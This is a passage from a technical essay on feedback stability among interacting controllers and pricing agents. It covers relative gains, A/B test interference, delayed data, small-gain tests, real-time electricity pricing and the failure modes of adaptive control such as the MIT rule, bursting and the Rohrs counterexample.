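The same two runs can be done in a market with little change. A seller raises its price slightly and records how many customers it loses before rivals react, then again after they have. As an invented example, suppose that either of two sellers loses 200 customers a day if it raises its price by €1, and that 150 of them go to the other seller. When the first seller does this, the rival raises its own price by €0.75 to keep its customer numbers steady, which sends 0.75 × 150 = 112.5 customers back. The first seller's net loss is 87.5, and λ = 200/87.5 = 2.3.

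Both figures are correct, but a pricing agent that relies on the wrong one can make serious errors. Suppose the agent learned from data in which the rival always responded, and its rule corrects a shortfall of customers in a single step. If the rival then freezes its price, because of an outage or a cap, each correction becomes 2.3 times as strong as it should be. That is above the limit of 2, so the seller's customer numbers swing more widely each day, even though the seller has changed nothing.

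The ratio equals Bristol's λ only if the rival fully restores its customer numbers. If the rival copied the €1 rise instead, 150 customers would return, leaving a loss of 50 and a ratio of 4. Either figure is useful if recorded with the rival's response.

A seller cannot make its rivals hold their prices fixed, but it can often take the first reading before they respond. In the market where buyers' agents check hourly and sellers reprice at midnight, it can do this during the day after a price change. The second reading has to wait until prices settle, which never happens in a market that already cycles. The same method works for load. An operator moves some of its requests to another queue and measures the waiting time there before other operators' routers have refreshed their data, then again afterwards. If the wait first rises by 40 milliseconds but later stands only 10 milliseconds above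 its original level because other operators have moved requests away, the ratio is 4.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the response

Companies usually measure such effects with an A/B test, which applies the new setting to a random part of the traffic or products and compares the results with the rest. When both groups share a price, a queue or a cable, this comparison can miss how other systems respond. A small test group hardly moves the shared variable, so the other systems have little to respond to. If they do respond, the response affects both groups, and subtracting one group's results from the other's removes it.

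Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, measured how large the error in an A/B test can be when both groups share a network link. Netflix had capped the bitrate of its video during the pandemic, which successfully relieved congestion. Yet in an A/B test, capped traffic had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped traffic. The researchers then took two similar 100-gigabit links to the same internet provider and capped 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other for five days. Within each link, capped traffic again had about 5% lower throughput. But comparing the two links showed that capping nearly all traffic raised throughput by 12%, and even the uncapped traffic on the mostly capped link gained 16%. Uncapped traffic had been taking up the capacity that capped traffic released. The evidence is strong, with about 14 million video sessions, but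 the method is rarely available. This was the only suitable pair among Netflix's hundreds of locations and thousands of links.

Price tests can fail in the same way. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) shows that a test can recommend a price cut when a rise would be profitable. In an invented example, a platform charges €10 per booking, and each booking costs it €4. Each half of its listings sells 100 bookings a day, for a profit of €600. The platform raises the price of one half to €11. That half now sells 85, partly because some customers switch to the cheaper half, which sells 105. The test compares 85 × €7 = €595 with 105 × €6 = €630 and finds a loss of €35. If the platform had raised every price, there would have been no cheaper half to switch to, each half would have sold 90, and profit per half would have risen from €600 to €630.

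Johari and colleagues propose a correction for tests that split the listings equally. The cheaper half gained 5 bookings compared with the period before the test, and for small price changes the more expensive half must have lost about 5 to it. Subtracting 5 from the cheaper half's bookings and adding 5 to the other half's recovers the right answer, provided demand did not drift between the two periods. The problem doesn't seem to be rare. When they fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb in major US cities, tests that randomise listings could give the wrong sign in every market.

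The corrected figure still leaves out competitors' responses to a higher price, because the correction covers only customers moving between a platform's own listings. Measuring those responses requires changing the whole price for long enough that rivals notice and settle. Spang and colleagues recommend switchback experiments, which alternate between turning the new setting on and off for everyone, and staged rollouts that measure the result at each stage. If a switchback's periods are shorter than the rivals' reaction time, it measures only the effect seen in the first of Bristol's two runs.

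### Where the relative gain misleads

The formula uses settled values, so it describes slow changes. Skogestad and Postlethwaite point out that engineers can also calculate the measure separately for each speed of variation, contrary to the common view that it is useless for faster changes. They show why this matters with a model of a pressurised oil and gas vessel. In the model, λ is 1 for very slow and very fast changes, which suggests the obvious pairing, but at the intermediate speed where the controllers would work, λ is about 0.25 and the opposite pairing is better. Shortening the delay in the process from five seconds to one makes the obvious pairing best again. For a seller, this means measuring over the period in which the pricing agents make corrections, whether that is an hour or a month.

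One loop can also affect another when λ is 1, because λ measures only influence that returns to the loop where it started. In another example, u1 moves y2 five times as strongly as it moves y1, but u2 has no effect on y1, and λ is exactly 1. The group is stable, but an ordinary change in the first loop pushes the second far off target. A large seller could easily affect a small one in this way.

The rules for interpreting relative gains become even less reliable as the number of loops grows. Two loops are stable together if each is stable alone and has a relative gain of 1 at all frequencies. Johansson's *Decentralized control and decoupling* states this rule for groups in general, but Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a four-loop process that meets both conditions and is still unstable. The stability of a large group therefore has to be calculated for the group as a whole.

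The relative gain array is undefined when several systems control the same quantity. With two voltage controllers on one line, for example, all four gains are 1 and the formula divides by zero. The group gain K matters instead, and the line's operator can measure it directly by changing the voltage slightly and seeing what fraction of the change has disappeared by the next step. *Interaction* describes two motors with integral action driving one shaft, where a brief measurement error in one motor leaves it permanently braking against the other while the speed stays on target. The chapter recommends using a single integrator for the shaft and sharing its output between the motors.

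The rule against negative values applies to processes that settle without control. For processes that run away, Hovd and Skogestad show that negative relative gains can be the right choice. In their model of a chemical reactor, the pairing with negative values stayed stable with any one or two of its three controllers switched off, but it was extremely slow, with a time constant of about a week. A market in which two pricing formulas drive each other upward is also a runaway process, so an operator should not apply the table to it unchanged.

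Finally, the gains can change. *Dynamic analysis and control design for the gas distribution and storage system* (2026), a study for the planned European fusion plant EU-DEMO, found weak interaction without gas recirculation and very strong interaction with it. In a market, the cross gains depend on how buyers' agents weigh prices, which a new model release can change suddenly. An operator therefore has to repeat the measurement after every update. Bristol's comparison also assumes that the other systems would respond to the same step in the same way twice. A rival that learns from the first price change may respond differently to the next one, and the ratio then mixes coupling strength with the effect of learning.

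## Checking stability with learning switched off

The first stability calculation treats every system as frozen and works out whether a disturbance would die out if no system's rule changed.

This calculation comes first because systems usually act much faster than they learn. The seven voltage controllers enlarge a deviation more than a hundredfold in 50 minutes, so if they retrain overnight, the line's protection will have tripped hours earlier. Learning could help if it cut each controller's fraction from 0.3 to 0.28 in time, which would bring K down to 1.96. But each controller would be learning from records of a line that the other six are also disturbing, and an owner who retrains in a simulator without the others would probably raise the fraction instead. A group that is unstable with learning switched off therefore needs fixing before anyone considers its learning, though a group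 that passes this check can still become unstable once it learns.

### Old data lower the limit

If every system acts on a reading that is d steps old, the deviation follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d).

Four controllers with k = 0.3 have a group gain of 1.2, which is safe with fresh readings. The table shows how a 10-volt disturbance at step 0 changes over time.

| Step | Fresh readings | Readings one step old |
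|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 19.1 |

When the readings are old, the controllers do nothing at first because their readings don't yet show the disturbance. They then lower the voltage by 12 volts, which is already too much, and by another 12 a step later because their readings still show the line 10 volts too high.

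*A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976) shows that the group is stable exactly when K is strictly between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* (Matsunaga) extends this result to two variables that affect each other.

The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the variable swings forever at constant size, as in x(t) = cos(ωt). The change from one step to the next is also a swing, of size 2sin(ω/2). The delayed correction K·x(t−d) can produce this change only if the two swings line up in time, which requires ω = π/(2d+1), and have the same size, which requires K = 2sin(ω/2). Substituting the first condition into the second gives the limit on K. The swing repeats every 4d + 2 steps, so a slowly fading swing that repeats every ten measurements suggests that the data are about two steps old.

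| Age of data (d) | Limit on K | Systems allowed at k = 0.3 | Period at the limit | Largest K without any swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 steps | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 steps | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 2 | 10 steps | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 1 | 14 steps | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.285 | none | 22 steps | 0.067 |

With data five steps old, even one controller at k = 0.3 is unstable. For delayed data, the last column uses the formula dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹, which Berezansky and Braverman (2009) quote in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*. An operator who wants the variable to return smoothly has to stay far below the stability limit, at no more than about a quarter of it when d = 2.

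Acting more often does not help if the data stay equally old. If readings are always two minutes old, systems that act every two minutes have d = 1 and can together correct up to 100% of the deviation each time. If they act every 30 seconds, d is 4 and the limit falls to 35%. The limit per minute changes much less, rising from 50% to 69%. Speeding up a controller without lowering its fraction k can therefore destabilise the group.

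Controllers in real systems rarely all read data of the same age. Suppose two controllers with k = 0.3 read a current meter and a third reads one that is 20 steps behind. The deviation follows x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) − 0.3·x(t−20). *Stability of a delay difference system* (2006) shows that the deviation in an equation of this form dies out, whatever the delay, if the absolute values of the two multipliers add up to less than one. Here they add up to 0.7, so the group is stable. If all three controllers used the slow meter, the limit on K would be 0.077, and their combined gain of 0.9 would be nearly twelve times that limit.

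Berezansky and Braverman prove a more general version, for groups in which some members would bring the variable back without overshooting if they acted alone. The whole group is stable if those members' combined gain exceeds the sum of the absolute values of everyone else's gains, and the ratio of the two doesn't get arbitrarily close to one. The other systems' data can be any age up to some fixed limit, and the gains and ages may change from step to step.

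Another of their results suits an operator who knows the longest delay but not which controller has which delay. The group is stable if K is below one half, K times the greatest age of the data in steps is at most one quarter, no system pushes the variable away from its target, and the corrections do not fade to nothing. Seven controllers with data up to two steps old could then correct at most 1.8% each. The exact limit would allow 8.8% each if all the data were two steps old.

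### The small-gain condition

To check the small-gain condition, an engineer needs to know only the size of each system's response. If a system is stable alone, its gain at a given frequency is the factor by which it enlarges or shrinks a steady oscillation at that frequency. Two such systems are stable when connected if the product of their gains is below one at every frequency (Kastendiek, Niehues and colleagues, 2025, *Phase and gain stability for adaptive dynamical networks*).

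This holds because each trip around the loop shrinks the disturbance. With gains of 0.8 and 0.9, a disturbance of size 1 comes back no larger than 0.72, then no larger than 0.52, and so on. Even if every return adds to the last, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. One gain can be large if the other is small enough, so gains of 3 and 0.2 also pass.

For a network, the analyst writes the gains in a matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the size of system i's largest response to system j. The condition is that the largest eigenvalue is below one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a pattern that it otherwise leaves unchanged. Suppose each seller in a market changes its price by 40% of every rival's last price change. With three sellers, if all prices rise by €1, each seller next adds €0.40 for each of its two rivals, or €0.80. The eigenvalue is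 0.8, and the changes die out. With four sellers it is 1.2, so a rise of €1 leads to rises of €1.20 and then €1.44.

Checking this market's loops one at a time would miss the problem. The strongest loop, between two sellers, has a gain of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but the loops overlap and their effects add up. The matrix includes these combined effects.

A group can fail the small-gain test and still be stable, because the test does not account for signs and timing. It assumes the worst case, in which every returning disturbance adds to the original one, but a correction normally opposes it. Kastendiek and colleagues give a minimal example, a variable that falls in proportion to its own size and returns to zero for any positive constant of proportionality. When the analyst splits this loop into two systems, one of them accumulates its input, so its gain becomes arbitrarily large for slow oscillations.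 The loop then fails the test's requirement that the product of the two gains stay below one. They therefore also use a test based on phase, meaning how far each response lags behind its input, which shows that the loop is stable.

The voltage line has the same problem. It keeps any deviation until something removes it, so even one controller with k = 0.3 fails the test. The analyst can avoid this by treating the line and the two controllers with fresh data as one system, which keeps only 40% of its deviation at each step. The group then passes the test as long as the other controllers' gains add up to less than 0.6, the same result as before for data of mixed ages.

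In *Global Asymptotic Stability for General Linear MIMO Distributed Systems*, O'Keeffe, Riverso and colleagues (2018) applied a small-gain test to a direct-current power network whose voltage controllers adapt. The test compares how quickly each unit settles alone with how strongly its neighbours push it. The network failed the test because its units are strongly coupled. The researchers then proved that the same network is stable with a different design, in which each controller also receives estimates from its neighbours' controllers. They describe an exact alternative, calculating the eigenvalues of the whole connected system, but this requires one party to have a complete model and repeat the calculation whenever the network changes. In a large network, it also becomes hard to tell which controller to retune. Rival owners who will not share models can still exchange upper limits on their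 gains, which is enough for the small-gain test.

### Two book sellers with a loop gain of 1.27

When every response pushes in the same direction, their effects cannot cancel, so the small-gain condition is exact for fixed proportional rules. The two sellers of the book on fly genetics are an example. The post in the AI Incident Database gives bordeebook's multiplier more precisely, as 1.270589. Multiplying it by profnath's 0.9983 gives a loop gain of 1.268, so prices rose 26.8% per round.

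A round took about a day. On the day after the biologist's lab noticed the prices, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate would bring it within $50 of the recorded peak, so two fixed rules explain the final rise without any learning.

With a loop gain below one and nothing else in the rules, both prices would have shrunk towards zero. To settle at a sensible price, a pricing rule also needs an input from outside the loop, such as the seller's cost. Suppose each seller had applied its multiplier to the average of the rival's price and a reference price of $40. The gains would have halved to 0.50 and 0.64, with a product of 0.32, and the prices would have settled at about $48 and $56. They would still have settled with up to 88% of the weight on the rival's price.

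The run ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, the same multiple of profnath's price as before, so its rule was apparently still running.

### Electricity customers who see the wholesale price

In the market for the book, each price pushed the other up. When high prices reduce demand, the loop corrects itself, but it can overcorrect. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) studies what happens if households and firms pay the wholesale electricity price as it changes. In most US regions, the wholesale market sets a new price every five minutes.

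Their model has producers, consumers and a system operator that has to match supply to demand. The operator knows what each producer charges, but consumers submit no bids, so it has to guess their demand. In the basic version it assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and many real forecasts are variations on this. It then sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed. Consumers see the price and buy until one more unit is worth no more to them than it costs. The operator records this demand, and the next round begins. In symbols, if λ is the price, D(λ) is the demand at that price and C(q) is the cost of the last unit when output is q, then

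λ(t+1) = C(D(λ(t))).

The stability of this loop depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise output. Suppose these are 0.4 and 0.5. If the price is 10% above its balance point, demand is about 4% too low. The operator plans for this demand, which producers will supply at a price about 8% below balance. The next price is about 6.4% above balance, the one after that is about 5.1% below, and the swings die out. Each step multiplies the deviation by −0.4/0.5 = −0.8, as a group gain of 1.8 would. If home batteries and automatic appliances raise the elasticity of demand to 0.6, the multiplier becomes −1.2 and the swings grow.

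Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the price returns to balance from any starting point if the ratio of the two elasticities stays below some number less than one at all prices. As with the small-gain condition, a market can fail this test and still be stable. In one of their examples, part of the demand does not depend on price. The market fails the test because the ratio reaches 2 at very low prices, where the responsive demand is large. But when the fixed demand is 0.3 in the model's units, the market can be proved stable with a modified elasticity that weights price and quantity differently. The modified ratio is at most 0.872, and the ordinary ratio at the balance point is about 0.86. In simulation, the price no longer settles when the fixed demand is below 0.25.

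A market can be stable in the strict sense and still swing widely as the ratio approaches one. For a market with constant small disturbances, Roozbehani and colleagues showed that the average change in the logarithm of supply from one interval to the next is at most C/(1 − θ), where θ is the highest value of the ratio and C depends on the size of the disturbances. This limit is 2C when θ is 0.5 and 10C when θ is 0.9.

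They also simulated 24 hours of trading, with average demand of about 4 gigawatts, and compared volatility with that of a market whose customers do not see the changing price. In one run almost all demand depended on the price. The ratio at the balance point is about 1.4, and volatility was 51 times as high as in the comparison market. With the fixed part of demand at its average, total demand jumps between about 0.3 and 7.1 gigawatts every five minutes under the model's equations. In another run about 70% of demand ignored the price. The ratio is about 0.6, and volatility was 2.3 times as high. The responsive customers had twice the elasticity of the producers in both runs, so much of the difference in volatility comes from the share of customers who respond. A few homes with automatic controls will do little harm, so a tariff that worked in a small pilot may still fail when everyone adopts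 it.

Better forecasts do not reliably stabilise the market. Roozbehani and colleagues tried forecasts that combine several past values of demand. Once the highest ratio exceeded 1.05, none of these forecasts stabilised the market from every starting point, though some could stabilise it after small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3. Setting the price after each interval instead of before it produces the same dynamics if customers expect the next price to equal the last one, but customers then bear the risk of a wrong guess.

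The model leaves out congested power lines, losses and limits on generating capacity. It also lets customers change their consumption instantly, and Roozbehani and colleagues note that a limit on how fast they can do so would stabilise the market. The model also omits uncertain generation, such as wind power. Where supply is volatile, responsive demand may be worth some extra risk of swings. Their proofs and simulations show which ratio to measure, but not how close that ratio is to one in any real market.

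### Agents that react to a shared record

In the examples so far, systems react to a current or recent value. Agents may instead react to a record that accumulates over time, such as a backlog, a reputation score or a shared memory file. Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, gives a stability condition for a simple case with two agents. D is the gap between their actions, and S is a shared record of past gaps:

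S(t+1) = (1 − γ)·S(t) + β·D(t)
D(t+1) = D(t) − 4ηβ·S(t)

The symbol γ is the fraction of the record that fades at each step. The coupling β measures both how much a gap adds to the record and how strongly the record pushes the agents. The responsiveness η is how far an agent moves for a given push. Each agent moves by 2ηβS, in opposite directions, which is where the 4 comes from. The gap closes if and only if

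4ηβ² < γ.

One of the paper's intermediate formulas has 2ηβ² instead, but the two equations above do give the published condition.

Dividing the condition by γ gives 4ηβ²/γ < 1. The left side is the group gain once the record has filled. If the gap stayed at D for a long time, the record would fill up to βD/γ, and the agents would then remove 4ηβ²D/γ at every step. The gain has the same limit when the data are one step old, and the two cases are identical at γ = 1, where the record holds only the last gap. With a smaller γ, old gaps stay in the record longer and add up, so the agents have to react less to stay within the limit. If the record never fades (γ = 0), the agents overshoot more each time, however weak the coupling.

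Suppose two agents share a stream of jobs, D is the difference in their workloads, and the record loses 20% per step. With η = 0.05, the stability limit on β is 1. The swings in workload shrink by about 4% per step at β = 0.8 and grow by about 4% per step at β = 1.2. In Grassi's own simulations, the limit is β ≈ 1.58. The oscillations faded slowly at 1.55, and at 1.65 they grew until the system diverged.

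The linear model covers two identical agents whose responses are always proportional. Its parameters never change, so it describes frozen agents, even though they have memory. It also lets the record grow without limit, whereas real records fill up. Grassi tested a version in which the record saturates, and the gap still closed in that run. Saturation doesn't move the threshold, because the record behaves as in the linear model when deviations are small, but it can change what happens beyond the threshold. If 4ηβ² is above γ but below 1, small swings grow and large ones shrink, so the agents keep swinging by a limited amount, which an operator watching only for divergence would miss.

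Grassi also reports that the condition does not depend on the number of agents and that a simulated population of a million agents converged. This independence is a property of mean-field models, in which each agent responds to the population average, so adding agents does not strengthen the combined correction. The voltage controllers differ because each adds its full correction to the line. Before relying on the condition for a large group, an operator should therefore check whether each new agent reduces the others' effect on the shared record or adds its own effect on top of theirs.

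## Checking what changes when one system learns

A controller with a fixed rule runs one feedback loop, in which it measures the shared variable, acts, and measures again. Learning adds a second loop around the first, because each result also changes the rule that determines the next action. This second loop has its own gain and stability limit.

One voltage controller is enough to show the effect. It removes a fraction k of the deviation x at every step, as before, but then adjusts k:

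k(t+1) = k(t) + g·x(t)·x(t+1).

k rises if the deviation keeps the same sign after a correction, because the correction was too small, and falls if the sign flips. The learning rate g is 0.005 and k starts at 0.3. The table tracks disturbances of 10 and 25 volts.

| Step | Deviation (10 V case) | k | Deviation (25 V case) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.65 | 17.5 | 2.49 |
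| 2 | 2.5 | 0.74 | −26.0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.74 | −20.6 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 38.8 | −1.11 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.74 | 81.7 | 14.76 |

The small disturbance leaves the controller better tuned than before, but the large one makes the voltage run away. The best value of k is 1, and each update multiplies the distance from it by 1 − g·x². An update therefore moves k further from 1 when g·x² exceeds 2, which is also the limit on the group gain K for the voltage. The value of g·x² is 0.5 at 10 volts and 3.1 at 25 volts. A check at the start with k frozen at 0.3 passes in both cases.

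### The MIT rule

Engineers met this problem in the 1950s, when they wanted autopilots that could retune themselves as an aircraft changed speed and height. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes a method published in 1958 that became known as the MIT rule. It adjusts a setting in whichever direction reduces the error, at a speed proportional to the error. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several cases to explain why some practitioners distrust adaptive control, starting with the MIT rule's unpredictable failures.

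In the standard example, the controller multiplies an incoming signal r by an adjustable factor kc and passes it to a process with an unknown gain kp. A reference model with gain km receives the same signal and produces the output that the designer wants. If e is the process output minus the model output ym, the rule is

dkc/dt = −g·e·ym.

Suppose the process is second-order, meaning that its output y responds through two lags: y″ + a·y′ + b·y = kp·kc·r. The model follows the same equation with km in place of kp·kc. When r has a constant size R, the model output settles at km·R/b. Subtracting the two equations, differentiating once and inserting the rule gives

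e‴ + a·e″ + b·e′ + (g·km·kp·R²/b)·e = 0.

By the Routh test, the error grows if g·km·kp·R² exceeds ab². The following numbers use b = 1, so this limit equals ab.

Let a, b, km and kp all be 1, and let g be 0.5, so the limit is 1. For a signal of size 1, the left side is 0.5 and the swings in the error halve about every 3.9 time units. For a signal of size 2, with the same settings, the left side is 2 and the swings double about every 3.9 time units. The signal appears squared because it affects both the error and the size of the update. A learning system that passed its tests in a calm market therefore has four times the effective learning gain when typical price movements double.

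Dividing the update by 1 + ym² removes this danger. The left side becomes g·R²/(1 + R²), which stays below 0.5 however large the signal is. Another solution is to choose an update rule for which some measure of the total error provably never increases. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that this approach, which uses Aleksandr Lyapunov's stability theory, became the foundation of the field.

The calculation also depends on modeling the process correctly. If an engineer overlooks the second lag and includes only one, the same steps give no limit on the learning rate, so every rate appears safe and the engineer has no warning of the mistake.

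### Bursting

A learning system can also fail after performing very well for a long time. For example, a controller might act on a process whose output is y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t), where u is the controller's input and the true values of a and b are both 0.5. The controller estimates a and b from its data, then chooses the input that should bring the output to a target of 1 in one step.

Once the output settles at 1, the input is also 1, and the data show only that a + b = 1. More generally, once the output settles under a constant input, the data determine only the ratio b/(1 − a). All pairs of estimates with the correct ratio fit the data equally well, so measurement noise can move the estimates along the line of such pairs without the data correcting them.

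| Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Output at rest | Each step multiplies a deviation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | −1.5 |

The output stays on target in every row of the table, even as the controller loses its stability. This loss can't be detected from the controller's model either, because the model always predicts that a deviation will vanish in one step. With the last pair of estimates, a deviation of 0.01 grows past 0.1 within six steps.

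The swing then provides enough information to find both a and b. When the output is 1.1, this controller's input is 0.6 and the next output is 0.85, so 1.1a + 0.6b = 0.85. Together with a + b = 1, this gives a = b = 0.5. The controller is well tuned again, the output settles, and the drift can restart. Engineers call this pattern bursting.

Variation in the data solves this problem. A signal is persistently exciting if, in every time window of some fixed length, it varies enough for the learner to tell all the parameters apart. Mathematically, if we multiply the column vector (y, u) at each step by its transpose and add up the resulting matrices over any such window, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum must stay above some fixed positive number. If y = u = 1 throughout, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector is the direction in which one estimate rises and the other falls by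 the same amount.

A controller that works well removes the variation it needs to learn from. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, simulated a controller with four adjustable weights that learned while it acted. The slowest part of the learning had a time scale of about 2,300 steps when random disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.18, and about 78,000 steps when the standard deviation was 0.10. After 40,000 steps in the quieter setting, the controller's response was accurate near the target but badly wrong for deviations beyond about 0.5, which it had rarely seen. An operator can therefore learn little about how such a system will handle a large shock from its record in quiet conditions.

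Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the conflict between probing a process and keeping it safe to Feldbaum, who in 1960 called for "dual control", in which every action does both. Machine learning researchers call the same trade-off exploration versus exploitation.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many lags separate the input from the output. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, tested what happens when this is slightly wrong. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used the process

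2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller's designer knows about the first factor, an ordinary lag with a time constant of 1. The second factor describes dynamics about 15 times faster, which designers commonly neglect. The controller adjusts two parameters, one for the reference signal and one for feedback from the output, to make the output follow the model 3/(s + 3).

If the feedback strength is fixed, the full process is stable up to a strength of about 17.0. The simulations began at 0.65, far inside this range. The simplified model has no such limit, so nothing in the design prevents the learner from going past 17.

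| Reference signal | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen in 20 time units |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | settles, drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | settles, drifts for longer, then unstable |

At frequency 16.1, the process output lags its input by exactly half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose a swing adds to it. No setting of the two parameters can make the process match the model there, because the process can only respond in step or exactly out of step, while the model lags by about 79 degrees. An error of at least 18% of the signal's size always remains, so the learning never stops. Rohrs and colleagues found violent instability while both parameters were still well inside the range that was stable according to a linear analysis.

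The slow drift in the last two rows does not require a disturbance at a particular frequency. The learning rule multiplies the error by the measured output, and a disturbance on the output appears in both. Its square is positive on average, so the updates keep moving the feedback strength in the same direction until it passes the limit. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that remainder makes the drift take four times as long but does not prevent it. A small constant error in a meter would be enough to cause the drift.

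The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In the milder journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted adaptive control where the operator can fall back on a controller known to be stable, or has some other "safety net".

In a commentary published with the journal version, Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, traced the drift to the constant reference signal. Such a signal lets learning come to rest anywhere along a line of settings, and disturbances can push the parameters along that line. This is the problem behind bursting. In Rohrs's example, every pair in which the reference parameter exceeds the feedback strength by 0.5 gives the right output at rest, so 17.5 and 17.0 work as well there as 1.15 and 0.65. With a sinusoidal reference signal, the line shrinks to a point. Following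 the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström advised monitoring how informative the signals are and, when they are not, adding variation or switching the adaptation off.

Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and counts it among the failures that engineers can explain and avoid. He also points out that a model identified while one controller is running is valid only for a limited range of controllers. This applies to the counterexample, where the one-lag model is good at a feedback strength of 0.65 and useless at 17. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, consider Rohrs's explanation of the simulations incomplete, but accept the main finding that the algorithms of the time could not limit how fast a signal the controller would react to.

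The replies explain the instability but don't remove it. Rohrs and colleagues also answered the advice about informative signals by pointing out that the inputs that destabilized their process would pass the usual test for excitation. The signals have to vary at frequencies where the model is accurate.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

An early adaptive controller, the MH-96, flew on the third of NASA's X-15 rocket planes, the only one with such a controller. The MH-96 kept its gain as high as it could by holding the control loop at the edge of a small oscillation. On 15 November 1967, the plane went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, as *The X-15 3-65 Accident* recounts. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed.

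Accounts differ on how much the controller contributed to the crash. In the usual account, there was an electrical disturbance, then the pilot, Adams, misread an instrument and steered further off course until the aircraft spun. The controller mattered only after he had left the spin and was diving, when it kept its gain too high and the aircraft pitched up and down until it broke up. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky put more weight on the controller. They reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96 and a full flight model, then designed a replacement controller with a stability proof. Hovakimyan and colleagues see the crash as confirmation that ideas in that period went to flight test with very little analysis.

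The simulation makes it credible that the controller behaved badly in the dive, but doesn't show whether Adams would have recovered with fixed gains. A single crash with several causes is also weak evidence of how often adaptation fails. Dydek and colleagues call the programme largely a success, with this flight as the one exception.

### Remedies and what they cost

The failures above come mainly from updates that are too large for the process and from parameters that drift when the data contain too little information. Most remedies address only one of these causes.

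| Remedy | Prevents oversized updates | Prevents drift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-scale separation: learning much more slowly than the process moves | Yes | No, only delays it | Slow response to real changes |
| Stopping adaptation when signals are uninformative | No | Yes, if the test covers the right frequencies | No learning in calm periods |
| Dead zone: ignoring errors below a threshold | No | Yes, if disturbances stay below it | A lasting error up to the threshold |
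| Leakage: pulling parameters steadily towards a default | Hardly | Yes, if the pull is strong enough | Wrong settings even with perfect data |
| Parameter bounds | No, but limits the damage | Yes, if the whole range is safe | No adaptation beyond the range |
| Added test signals | No | Yes, if they outweigh the disturbances | Deliberate disturbance of the shared variable |

In the MIT example, cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the largest safe signal from 1.4 to 4.5, but the error then takes about 21 time units to shrink to a third, up from about 6. Rohrs and colleagues cite work by Ioannou and Kokotovic, who found that the range of stable behaviour depends on how much faster the neglected dynamics are than the modelled ones. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the fastest response that the model leaves out.

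Leakage limits how far a disturbance can push a learned value. Suppose a disturbance raises the feedback strength in Rohrs's example by 0.01 per time unit, and leakage removes 0.1% of its current value in the same time. The strength settles at 10, safely below the limit of 17. With half the leakage, it would head for 20 and cross the limit. Too much leakage makes the learned values less accurate. When Galatolo and Lippi used a leakage setting of 0.001, a weight with a correct value of 0.15 settled at 0.124, but learning near the resting point was about 40% faster. A setting of one millionth had no visible effect on the result. Machine learning engineers use the same technique and call it regularization.

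Bounds are easy to enforce but hard to choose. In Rohrs's example, a ceiling of 10 would stop the slow drift, but an engineer who has only the one-lag model has no reason to pick 10 over 100. A ceiling also would not reliably prevent the instability at 16.1, which began with parameters in the stable range. Test signals are also hard to use. Rohrs and colleagues thought that only signals strong enough to swamp the disturbance could counteract the drift, and warned that they were no panacea. For a seller, sending such signals means changing prices on purpose, and rivals' systems will react.

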